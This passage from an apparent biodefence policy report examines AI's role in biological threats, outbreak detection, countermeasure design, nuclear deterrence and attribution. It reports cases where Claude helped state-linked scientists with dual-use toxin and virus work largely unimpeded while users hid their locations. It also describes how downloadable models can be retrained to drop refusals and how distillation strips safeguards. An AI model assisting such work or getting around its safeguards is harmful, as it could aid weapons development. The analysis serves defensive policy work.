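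| 3 | A complete grant application for research on how certain viruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of natural toxins and software to optimise them, with a stated medical purpose | The work went largely unimpeded |
| 5 | Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The work went largely unimpeded, and the user asked for vague descriptions in progress reports |

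The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* goes further than the evidence. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". The experiments could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. In three of the five cases, the model did most of what the user wanted.

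All five cases involved working scientists, most of them with links to a state. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from reproducing known weapons. The filters did this, but they let through much of the advanced research that a state programme might want. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

The company also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count gives some sense of scale, but one company chose the cases and nobody outside it can check them. The cases show that state-linked researchers want American models badly enough to disguise who they are, and in the first case the platform's operator returned within days of a ban.

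When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter safeguards as a precaution. It now says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

### Models that anyone can download

An AI company's safeguards work only while the company runs the model, because it can then filter requests, keep records and close accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can run a copy on their own machines. They can retrain it to remove its refusals, and no one else sees what they ask. The developer cannot recall the copies if a later test shows that the model is dangerous.

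The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a doctrine that relies on company safeguards will work only for a limited time. Once a closed model is shown to help with a weapon, officials should assume that a downloadable one will do the same within months. The White House took 13 months to respond to the Microsoft study with its rules on buying DNA. If a downloadable model arrived four months after a closed one and the government again took 13 months to act, the country would have neither company safeguards nor new government rules to protect it for nine months.

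Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, could shorten the delay. Anthropic says that since February it has disrupted covert attempts by seven laboratories based in China to distil Claude. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model, and Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied answers had little to do with those subjects.

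Developers can test a model before they release it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese one. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements needed for success in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices, but said that the trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work.

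Officials need to compare a new model both with models already available and with a fixed baseline, such as people who have only the internet. The first comparison matters because a release adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it can miss small increases that add up. If each of ten successive models gave 10% more help than the last, every release could look harmless, yet the tenth would give about 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted in July 2026 that no mandatory federal framework required developers to assess biological risk before releasing a model.

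Downloadable models have practical limits for an attacker. The largest need expensive computers and a user who knows how to set them up. The attacker must also still obtain materials, then produce and deliver the weapon. A doctrine that concentrates on those physical barriers will stay useful after the safeguards against models giving dangerous advice have failed.

### A risk sum with missing numbers

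Suppose that attackers make N serious attempts a year and each has a probability p of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
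| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

If AI doubled the number of attempts and made each five times as likely to succeed, the annual risk would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Neither change looks dramatic by itself, and an official who looked only at the success rate would see that 199 of every 200 attempts still failed.

An attack also has to succeed at several steps, and AI does not help equally with all of them. If there were five steps (knowledge, troubleshooting, materials, production and delivery), each with a 25% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.1%. If AI raised the first two to 56%, the total would rise fivefold to about 0.5%. Even if AI made those two steps certain, the total would be only about 1.6%, because most attempts would still fail at one of the other three.

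The same improvement would help a well-equipped group far more. If the group has a 90% chance at each of the last three steps but still only 25% at each of the first two, its overall chance is 4.6% without AI and 23% with it. That is also a fivefold increase, but it adds 18 percentage points, while the novice gained less than half a point. This is a good reason for assessors to pay less attention to complete beginners and more to groups that lack only one or two specialists.

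Nobody knows the real value of any of these inputs. Attackers hide their attempts, especially the failures, so intelligence agencies cannot count them. The few known cases are too varied to give a success rate. The best measure of AI's effect comes from a trial that tested 2025 models on only part of the task. The calculation also leaves out how many people a successful attack would harm, which could range from a handful to millions.

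Some researchers fill the gaps by asking experts. Longterm Wiki cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which respondents put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI. They thought safeguards could bring it nearly back to 0.3%. These estimates are better than none, but forecasts can be far off. Forecasters in Hong's trial expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish, and only 5.2% did. The calculation is most useful for showing officials which assumption most affects their conclusion.

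### Rare attacks and an attacker's advantage

Experts disagree about how large the threat is. In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a RAND report of August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. An attacker needs to find only one gap, while defenders have to cover them all. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (2026), Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini warn that AI could help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons, though it could also improve detection and crisis response.

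The Livermore participants were less worried about terrorism and expected the threat to stay relatively low for the foreseeable future. They thought a usable weapon would remain too hard for individuals or small apocalyptic groups to make. An attacker has to store, move and deliver an agent as well as grow it. The participants thought new technology could help with some of this but could not replace so many different skills.

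These views can be reconciled because RAND asked who has the advantage once someone attacks, whereas the Livermore panel on terrorism asked how likely an attack is. Attackers could have the advantage even if attacks are unlikely. Another Livermore panel agreed with RAND that the attacker has the advantage, noting that a pathogen copies itself while health workers have to treat people one at a time.

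The main disagreement is about why biological attacks have been so rare. If the technical work has been too hard, AI could remove part of that protection. If hardly anyone wants to use such weapons, AI changes much less. The Livermore summary includes among its main conclusions that technical barriers "seem low" and that the near absence of attacks has no good explanation, although the panel on terrorism stressed how hard the weapons are to make. While the reason remains unclear, a government cannot safely assume that attacks will stay rare.

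Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable. This is sensible for defences that would also work against natural disease, but the argument is weaker for restrictions on legitimate research, which have drawbacks even if no attack comes.

On the scale used earlier for doctrinal assumptions, the evidence on lone novices remains a B, since controlled experiments suggest that 2025 models gave them modest help. The evidence on organised groups is a C, because nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps people with scientific training, although they may be the ones it helps most. The evidence on state programmes is also a C, since their work is secret and Anthropic's cases do not establish its purpose.

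Officials could improve the first two grades by repeating the 2025 trial with current models, harmless materials and a second set of volunteers who have studied biology. The new trial would have to be much larger. If about 6% of people finished without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. They would need fewer if participants had more than eight weeks and more of them finished.

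## Judging AI in outbreak detection and medical countermeasures

AI can help defenders notice an outbreak sooner and design drugs and vaccines faster. Researchers have measured gains in both, though mostly with familiar viruses and in small tests. Announcements by governments and companies mostly describe what they hope to achieve.

### The first signs of an outbreak

In 2022 doctors diagnosed polio in a young adult in New York State who had gone to hospital with paralysis. Only about one in 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people causes paralysis, according to *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance*, so one case suggests that about 2,000 people had already caught the virus. Laboratories then found the virus repeatedly in the sewage of several communities, but nobody else had developed paralysis by October 2024.

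People often shed a virus before they see a doctor, so sewage can give an earlier warning than a clinic. In Bethel, Alaska, a tribal health organisation detected influenza A in wastewater up to ten days before clinical data confirmed it, according to Pandora Report (2026). Lungfish (2026), a team that sequences wastewater, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case. Sewage testing can give these early warnings without AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory claims in a presentation that it uses data to identify outbreaks such as mpox and measles weeks ahead of conventional surveillance. Officials would need to know how many false alarms came with those early detections.

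AI could help most by combining data from different sources. Software can learn the normal pattern of fever cases at each hospital, measure how far today's count departs from it, and look for small departures elsewhere at the same time. Five extra patients in one emergency room could be chance, but they would be harder to dismiss if the local sewage also contained an unfamiliar virus and more traces of cough syrup than usual.

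The US Army plans a system of this kind. Its new strategy would combine environmental, clinical, logistics and intelligence data, and the officer who led the work said a human would always be in the loop (Vincent, 2026, *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*). Defense One reports that the Army wants to be able to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. The Department of Homeland Security is also rethinking how it detects biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed a national system that would join hospital, wastewater, air and genetic data. These are all plans, so they provide little evidence of how well such a system would work.

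### Recognising unfamiliar genetic material

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a known genetic sequence. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect something nobody was looking for. CASPER, an American network, has released data from 1,206 wastewater samples collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). A typical sample yields about a billion pairs of short fragments, called reads. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, the non-profit's software raises automatic alerts for known dangerous pathogens and checks separately for signs of genetic engineering.

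Very few sequencing reads from wastewater come from viruses that infect people. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, cites a study that could assign fewer than 0.6% of reads to any virus, even after the researchers had removed solids and bacterial cells. Most of the viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) adds that detection can depend less on which people are sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the signal.

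Sequencing also has difficulty with patient samples that contain little virus. *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* reports that it reliably detected hepatitis E virus in a patient's blood plasma at 1,000 units per millilitre, but recovering a nearly complete genome took about 50 times as much. The paper concludes that sequencing cannot yet replace targeted tests.

Recognising a new virus is even harder. Most programs compare reads with a library of reference genomes, and *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) warns that they may miss variants that differ greatly from every genome in the library. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes an alternative, a model trained on wastewater sequences to predict each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. A high prediction error means the sequence is unlike the training data. The developers tested the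 model on 5,000 sequences each from wastewater, human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters, and its errors on wastewater were clearly separate from its errors on the other three.

That was an early, easy feasibility test. A new respiratory virus may resemble the viruses already in a sewer much more closely than a mouse does. The model would also flag many harmless, uncatalogued bacteria as unusual.

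The evidence is better for engineered viruses. *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike-ins* describes how researchers added three engineered, HIV-derived particles to municipal wastewater. Their software looked for reads in which a natural genome joined inserted material, and found them for all three particles. It flagged about 85% of the reads that included a join with enough sequence on either side, but only 2.2% of all reads from the particles, so a sample would need about 45 reads from the virus, on average, to produce one flag. The method could also miss a genome that an AI tool had rewritten throughout, because there might be no join to find.

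### What twelve days are worth

Early warning matters because outbreaks grow by doubling. If infections double every T days and officials respond d days sooner, the number of infections when they begin is

I = I₀ × 2^(−d/T)

where I₀ is the number they would otherwise have faced. If cases double every four days, twelve days is three doublings, so the response starts with one-eighth as many infections. An outbreak of 8,000 would still be an outbreak of 1,000, which contact tracers might have a chance of controlling.

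| Doubling time | Infections if the response starts 4 days sooner | Infections if it starts 12 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 25% | 1.6% |
| 4 days | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 days | 71% | 35% |

The same formula gives the value of better sensors. If a new method can detect an outbreak with one-tenth as many infections, and cases double every four days, it raises the alarm about 13 days sooner. Sequencing twice as many reads might halve the infections needed for detection, which would gain at most four days. An agency can therefore compare the price of better software with that of more sequencing.

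These gains depend on officials acting at once. If they spend eight of the twelve days confirming the alarm, they start with half as many infections instead of one-eighth as many. Uganda shows that a fast response is possible. According to Pandora Report, it detected its 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in six days, notified the authorities in less than one and completed its first response measures within two more.

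The United States has recently had fewer people to receive a warning. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*) that the White House had as many as 30 staff working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, but that at times since then nobody there has worked solely on the subject.

### False alarms and poor data

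In a sample of a billion reads, an anomaly detector that wrongly flagged one read in a million would flag 1,000. Software therefore has to combine many weak signals before it alerts anyone. Suppose a network tests 200 sites twice a week and gives a false alarm for one sample in 1,000. It would raise about 21 false alarms a year. If it also caught one real outbreak a year, only about one alarm in 22 would be real.

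Unlike missile-warning crews, health officials can usually take a day to run a second test. If a different kind of test wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, only about one a year would remain.

Repeated false alarms also affect how people respond to the next one. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that Homeland Security has run in American cities since 2003, had produced 149 positive results by 2014, and officials linked none of them to an attack. Natural relatives of dangerous bacteria set off some of them. A mayor would have reason to hesitate before closing a subway in response to another alarm.

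Poor data can make a model's estimates wrong even when its mathematics is sound. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from Google searches. In a 2014 analysis, David Lazer and colleagues found that during the 2012–13 season it had predicted more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that American health officials recorded. News coverage can make healthy people search for symptoms. Hospital records omit sick people who never seek care, and sewage testing misses the roughly one-fifth of American homes that use septic tanks.

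A negative result is also hard to interpret. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* examines inconsistencies between repeat samples and between the programs that analyse them. Even for hepatitis A, a familiar virus, nobody had defined basic measures of how well wastewater detects cases until *Assessing the sensitivity and predictive value of wastewater* (Ramesh, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a plant serving about 2.2 million people in San Diego County. Officials should therefore be slow to announce that a city is free of a new virus when a model has found nothing in its sewers.

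### Predicting a virus and designing a treatment

Once scientists have a virus's genome, they need to know which parts of it are likely to change. EVEscape is a model for predicting this, described by Nicole Thadani and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. Using only sequences from before 2020, it anticipated the variation in the COVID-19 virus about as accurately as laboratory experiments did. However, the researchers tested it on a pandemic that had already happened, and it drew on decades of data about related viruses, which might not exist for an unusual pathogen.

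Such forecasts can guide the design of antibodies, proteins that stick to a virus and can stop it from entering cells. Factories can make antibodies as drugs, but a virus may mutate until they no longer stick. The Pentagon's GUIDE programme uses AI and supercomputers to redesign these antibodies so that they work again. One antibody has about 10⁴⁰ possible designs, according to Tech Briefs' *How GUIDE Is Revolutionizing Drug Development*, so the software predicts which changes would help and picks a few hundred designs to test in the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Restoring the efficacy of COVID therapeutics* explains that GUIDE optimises each design against several forms of the virus at once, so that a change that helps against one form doesn't weaken the drug against another.

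Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the GUIDE team made and tested 376 candidate antibodies in its COVID-19 work. According to the Pentagon office that leads GUIDE, the redesigned antibodies regained activity against Omicron subvariants without losing it against older variants.

*Preemptive optimization of a clinical antibody for broad neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a later project that tried to anticipate new variants. Researchers looked for weak points in AZD3152, an authorised antibody, by measuring the effects of many possible mutations in the virus. They then redesigned the antibody against 24 existing variants and 20 that might appear. The best version was 100 times as potent as the original against a variant that had escaped it. This approach is more useful for doctrine than repairing a drug after it has failed, because a government could commission the work in peacetime.

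Both projects measured how antibodies performed in the laboratory, which does not show how many patients a drug would save. Both also started with a good antibody and one of the most studied viruses. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Innovating antibody design driven by artificial intelligence* identifies sparse and uneven public data as an obstacle to designing antibodies from scratch, and that problem would probably be worse for a novel weapon.

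Design tools have nevertheless improved greatly. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the share of designed proteins that bind to their target rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 but only five in 2025.

### The Pentagon's and OpenAI's programmes

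Kadlec, who oversees biological defence at the Pentagon, wants to shorten response times so much that no adversary gains from a biological attack. Tune reports that his plan includes more training and a Biosurveillance Information Platform. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Pentagon work that analyses "billions of tweaks" to antibodies to prepare for new forms of the coronavirus. It says the work involves an unnamed former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. The description fits Kadlec, who headed the health department's preparedness office in Trump's first term. The number of designs a laboratory can make and test is more relevant to protection than the billions analysed by computer.

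Kadlec's office is also gaining money. The *Interagency Agreement* from the U.S. Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) lets the National Institutes of Health (NIH) transfer funds to the department for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. Mauroni cites reports that the NIH first sought to move $1.9 billion and that the sum fell to $700 million. He argues that the deal was unnecessary because the Pentagon and the health department already worked together on countermeasures. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reports that lawmakers objected because Congress had approved the money for biomedical research. The agreement is not specifically about AI, but it would give Kadlec's office more money to develop candidates that AI proposes.

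ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a different kind of preparation, a $150 million health department competition for drugs that each work against several viruses in the same family. Nine teams have won $2.5 million each for work on the families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. No approved drug yet does this for those families. If a team succeeded, doctors might have a drug to try on the first day of an outbreak of a related virus.

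OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biological research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May, announced sponsored access for vetted developers and trusted access for some government teams. Livermore is exploring how the model could help choose countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use it to screen altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to produce vaccines within 100 days of identifying a threat, also has access. Eligible organisations around the world have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

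OpenAI's May announcement lists partners and intended uses but reports no days saved or illnesses prevented. The company's June plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), is more cautious. It acknowledges that progress also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and trust, and calls for measurements that separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress". By that standard, GPT-Rosalind's value in an outbreak is still unproven.

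### Where the time went in 2020

The response to COVID-19 shows how much of a vaccine's timetable faster design could cut. The table follows Moderna's vaccine up to its authorisation, then the whole American vaccination campaign.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine after Chinese scientists publish the genome | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Make the first doses and begin a human trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
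| Check safety and choose a dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Run the large trial and obtain emergency authorisation | 27 July–18 December | 144 |
| Fully vaccinate half the US population, with all vaccines | 18 December–6 August 2021 | 231 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 573 days that passed before most Americans had protection. A tool that designed it in an hour would have shortened that wait by only about two days. More than 300,000 Americans had died by the time regulators authorised the vaccine.

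The two-day design time is also misleading, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. McDonald (2025), in *AI can help create new vaccines and drugs quickly*, notes that the virus's close relationship to these helped drive the global response. For a less familiar pathogen, design might take months, and AI could save far more time. In the U.S. Army's *The Known Unknowns*, a GUIDE official says that a successful countermeasure can take decades to develop.

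AI might shorten trials too. A large vaccine trial can report once enough volunteers have fallen ill to show a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases and has 15,000 people in the unvaccinated group. If 0.5% of them fall ill each month, the trial would take two months. If a forecasting model helped researchers find places where the rate will be 1%, the trial would take one month.

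American regulators required a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, and no forecast can shorten that. An AI system can predict that a vaccine is safe, but regulators would need a long record of accuracy before letting AI predictions replace observation. According to its *Data-as-a-Product*, the U.S. Army hopes AI can predict which candidates will succeed before anyone pays to manufacture them. That could save months, but a model that wrongly rejected the best candidate could waste more time than it saved.

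Manufacturing is another source of delay. To shorten it, the American government paid companies in 2020 to make vaccine doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. AI can help plan production, but only if there are trained workers, raw materials and a plant that makes the right kind of product.

Trust was a problem even when there was enough vaccine. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021, but it took another 109 days before half the population was fully vaccinated. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because most people needed two doses several weeks apart. But some people did not want the vaccine, and designing it faster would not have persuaded them and might have made some more suspicious.

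### Whether AI favours the defender

Kaelber argues that AI tools for biology will deliver cures before they cause harm, because the peaceful uses are so attractive. The progress on antibodies supports this, but one of his own examples shows why it is uncertain. A biotechnology company used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it carried DNA into 94% of the brain neurons of specially bred mice. The company wanted to treat brain disease, but Kaelber notes that a similar method might change which organ or species another virus attacks.

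Defenders also face delays that attackers do not, because they have to prove that a drug is safe, make millions of doses and persuade people to take them. If AI saved both sides the same number of days on design, the attacker would gain more, because design is a larger share of the attacker's work. The attacker would still have to do the physical work, where AI helps much less.

Defenders gain most from AI when they use it before an outbreak. They can design antibodies against variants that do not yet exist, test drugs against whole families of viruses and agree trial plans with regulators, so that much of the slow work is done before any attack. Kaelber says the cornerstone of defence should be the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. AI therefore probably favours the defender if the government has laboratories, factories and stockpiles ready, but may favour the attacker if the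 government waits for the first patients.

### Protection that works without identifying the germ

A country needs some way to slow a disease if it is to benefit from a vaccine that is ready in 100 days. If infections doubled every four days without running out of people to infect, they would grow about 33-million-fold in that time. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to eight days, the growth would be about 5,800-fold.

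Masks and cleaner air can protect people from an airborne pathogen even if nobody knows what it is. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Patel recommend more work on respirators, air filters, glycol vapours and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light. They object that Project BioShield, which spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, can pay only for defences against threats on an official list, and they want Congress to remove that limit. Both have an interest in the outcome because they work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes these technologies, but a designed pathogen would be unlikely to appear on a list written before it existed.

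The measured effects of ultraviolet lamps and masks vary a great deal. During a measles outbreak at a Philadelphia school in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, partly because children also caught measles outside class. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, published in 2022, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. That result measures the effect of persuading some people to wear ordinary masks, not how well a good respirator protects someone who always wears it.

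Several partial measures can together make an outbreak shrink. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If masks cut transmission by 40% and cleaner air cut the remainder by 45%, each patient would infect 3 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.99 others, and the outbreak would slowly shrink. With cleaner air alone, each would infect 1.65 others, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly. These percentages are invented, and a government would have to measure the real ones in its own schools, hospitals and offices.

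Masks and filters would do little against a disease that spread through food or insects. Ventilation takes years to install, and stored respirators expire. But air filters work without identifying a virus, so an attacker cannot defeat them by using a design tool to make the virus unrecognisable.

### What to require before relying on an AI tool

A biodefence doctrine should let officials depend on an AI tool only after a field trial. A detection system should run beside the existing one for at least a year, to cover every season, without its alarms triggering action. Testers could secretly add harmless engineered particles to some samples, as the researchers did with the HIV-derived ones. By the rule of thumb for rare events, the system would have to detect about 60 such samples in a row before officials could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20.

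The doctrine should also require stated error rates. An agency buying a detection tool should know how many people must be infected before it raises an alarm, how many false alarms it raises a year, and how many days earlier than doctors' reports it detects an outbreak. Those figures should be reported separately for cities and rural areas, since an average could hide places where the tool hardly works. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a statistical method for estimating the sensitivity of wastewater sequencing. For a design tool, the useful figures are the share of its designs that work in the laboratory and its results for viruses absent from its training data.

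Reserve capacity has to exist before the emergency. If a programme promises a few hundred antibody designs, the doctrine should name the laboratory that will test them, the factory that will make the best one and the money that will keep both ready. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense likewise wants datasets, testing facilities and experts in place before a crisis. An idle factory is expensive and its staff lose their skills, so the government could pay for one that makes ordinary medicines and can switch to emergency production within a stated number of days. It should then occasionally order a switch without warning to see whether the company can do it.

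Each tool also needs a fallback for when it fails, loses its data or cannot recognise something outside its training. Hospitals should keep the staff and targeted tests to investigate a strange illness without an AI alert, and officials should practise responding to an outbreak with the software switched off. They should also decide beforehand which actions each alert would justify. A single unconfirmed alert might justify a second test and a call to local hospitals, and a confirmed one might justify handing out respirators. Closing schools or giving people a new drug should require evidence from patients.

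## Deciding how to deter and answer a biological attack

Health officials can treat patients and hand out respirators without knowing where a pathogen came from, but a government that wants to punish an attacker has to know who it was. Several nuclear-armed states have reserved the right to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, or have hinted at it. A decision about whether to use nuclear weapons could therefore depend partly on the source of an outbreak.

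### Who has reserved a nuclear response

The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its definition of such attacks covered those on civilians and infrastructure but did not mention disease. Officials presenting the review gave biological and chemical weapons as examples, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the department had added only one sentence to its 2010 policy. NTI counted two new sentences and called the change unprecedented because it greatly widened what could count as extreme.

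The Biden administration kept the option but described it more cautiously. Its 2022 review extended nuclear deterrence to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. A Pentagon official said the review deliberately gave no definition or examples of such attacks and that the bar for nuclear use would be very high, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*.

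| State | Public position |
|---|---|
| Britain | Promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that keep their obligations, but may review this if chemical, biological or comparable new threats make it necessary (2021) |
| France | Would use nuclear weapons only to defend its vital interests, which it does not define. President Chirac warned in 2006 that states considering weapons of mass destruction against France risked a response that might not be conventional |
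| Russia | May use nuclear weapons if an enemy uses any weapon of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad (2024) |
| India | Keeps the option after a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces (2003) |
| China | Says it will never use nuclear weapons first |

Both American reviews also promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the NPT and keep their nuclear obligations. Read literally, the promise protects a state that has no nuclear weapons but secretly breaks the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2010 the United States reserved the right to change the promise if the biological threat grew. The 2018 review extended that reservation to all "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies", which could include AI-designed pathogens.

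### Whether the threat is worth making

Supporters of threatening nuclear retaliation for a biological attack point out that the United States has given up biological and chemical weapons and so cannot reply in kind. A hostile government might think it could survive a conventional war, especially if it had nuclear weapons of its own. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) argues that no other part of American military power can replace the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons. Leaving the threat vague also avoids telling an enemy how much harm it could do without facing a nuclear reply.

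The usual evidence that a nuclear threat can deter a biological attack comes from the 1991 Gulf War. That January, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would face terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oilfields or supported terrorism. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents but did not use them, and some officials credited the implied nuclear threat. But Iraq set fire to the oilfields despite the same warning. If the nuclear threat did deter Iraq, it was as a bluff, because Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear response.

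Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2000 that such bluffs create a "commitment trap". A president whose threat fails may feel obliged to carry it out to protect the country's reputation. By making the threat, the president also tells other governments that nuclear weapons are useful against more than nuclear attack, which gives them another reason to want their own. And a threat to kill hundreds of thousands of people is hard to believe when the case against their government may rest on probabilities.

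AI further weakens the threat of retaliation if it lets a small group do what once took a state. Such a group has no territory to threaten, and the country where it works may be an ally that knew nothing about it. In 2018 the Department of Defense said it would hold North Korea fully responsible for passing nuclear weapons technology to anyone else. The United States could make the same threat about biological weapons, but this would deter only sponsors, and a group with a downloaded AI model and commercial suppliers might not need a sponsor.

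When only states could engineer a dangerous virus, a weapon's sophistication was strong evidence that a state had made it. The more widely AI spreads that ability, the less investigators can infer from a weapon's design about who made it.

It would be safer to limit the nuclear reservation to attacks that a government orders or knowingly supports, and to say so publicly. Publishing an AI model that a terrorist later misused would not count as either. The United States would give up some ambiguity, but it would gain little by hinting at nuclear retaliation against a country that had no control over the attackers.

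### How investigators find the source

Attribution begins with patients. Doctors and epidemiologists look for a disease in an unusual place or season, or for several outbreaks that begin at the same time with no contact between their patients. In 1992 Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been on a particular day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military plant, a pattern that the official story of contaminated meat could not explain.

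Geneticists then compare the pathogen with known strains and look for signs of engineering. Intelligence officers look for people with the motive and means, while digital investigators examine orders, messages and laboratory records.

| Evidence | What AI adds | How AI could help mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Finds linked cases in large sets of hospital records | Invents patients or alters the apparent start of an outbreak |
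| Genetic | Compares a sequence with thousands of laboratories' past work | Removes signs of engineering or imitates another laboratory's habits |
| Intelligence | Translates and searches intercepted messages | Forges recordings, documents and witnesses |
| Digital | Connects purchases, accounts and AI requests | Creates false order histories, chat logs and laboratory notebooks |

The genetic tools work well under easy conditions. In a 2020 competition, entrants wrote software to identify which of about 1,300 laboratories had made a piece of engineered DNA. The best entries included the right laboratory in their top ten guesses about 95% of the time. However, the scientists who made the DNA had not tried to hide their work, and an attacker's laboratory might not be in the reference data.

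FELIX, a US government research programme, looks for traces of genetic engineering. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn it into a permanent service with a national library of engineering signatures and tools for recognising agents designed by AI. The library would need protection, because a forger who stole it could use it to imitate other laboratories' styles.

Digital evidence is plentiful but easy to disguise. Kaelber notes that users had hidden their countries in the five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed. An investigator who relied on an account's apparent location could have blamed the wrong state even if nobody had forged evidence.

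A government can also use forged evidence as an excuse to act. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the inquiry. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to biological weapons, so it could use more convincing documents, made with AI, to justify a nuclear strike. Buchanan and colleagues report that some participants in the Livermore workshop thought such accusations were already weakening the taboo against biological weapons.

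### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. When doctors diagnosed the first patient, in Florida, the health secretary mentioned that the man had recently drunk from a stream. The discovery of the letters soon showed that the infections were deliberate, but establishing this could take far longer with a virus that spreads from person to person.

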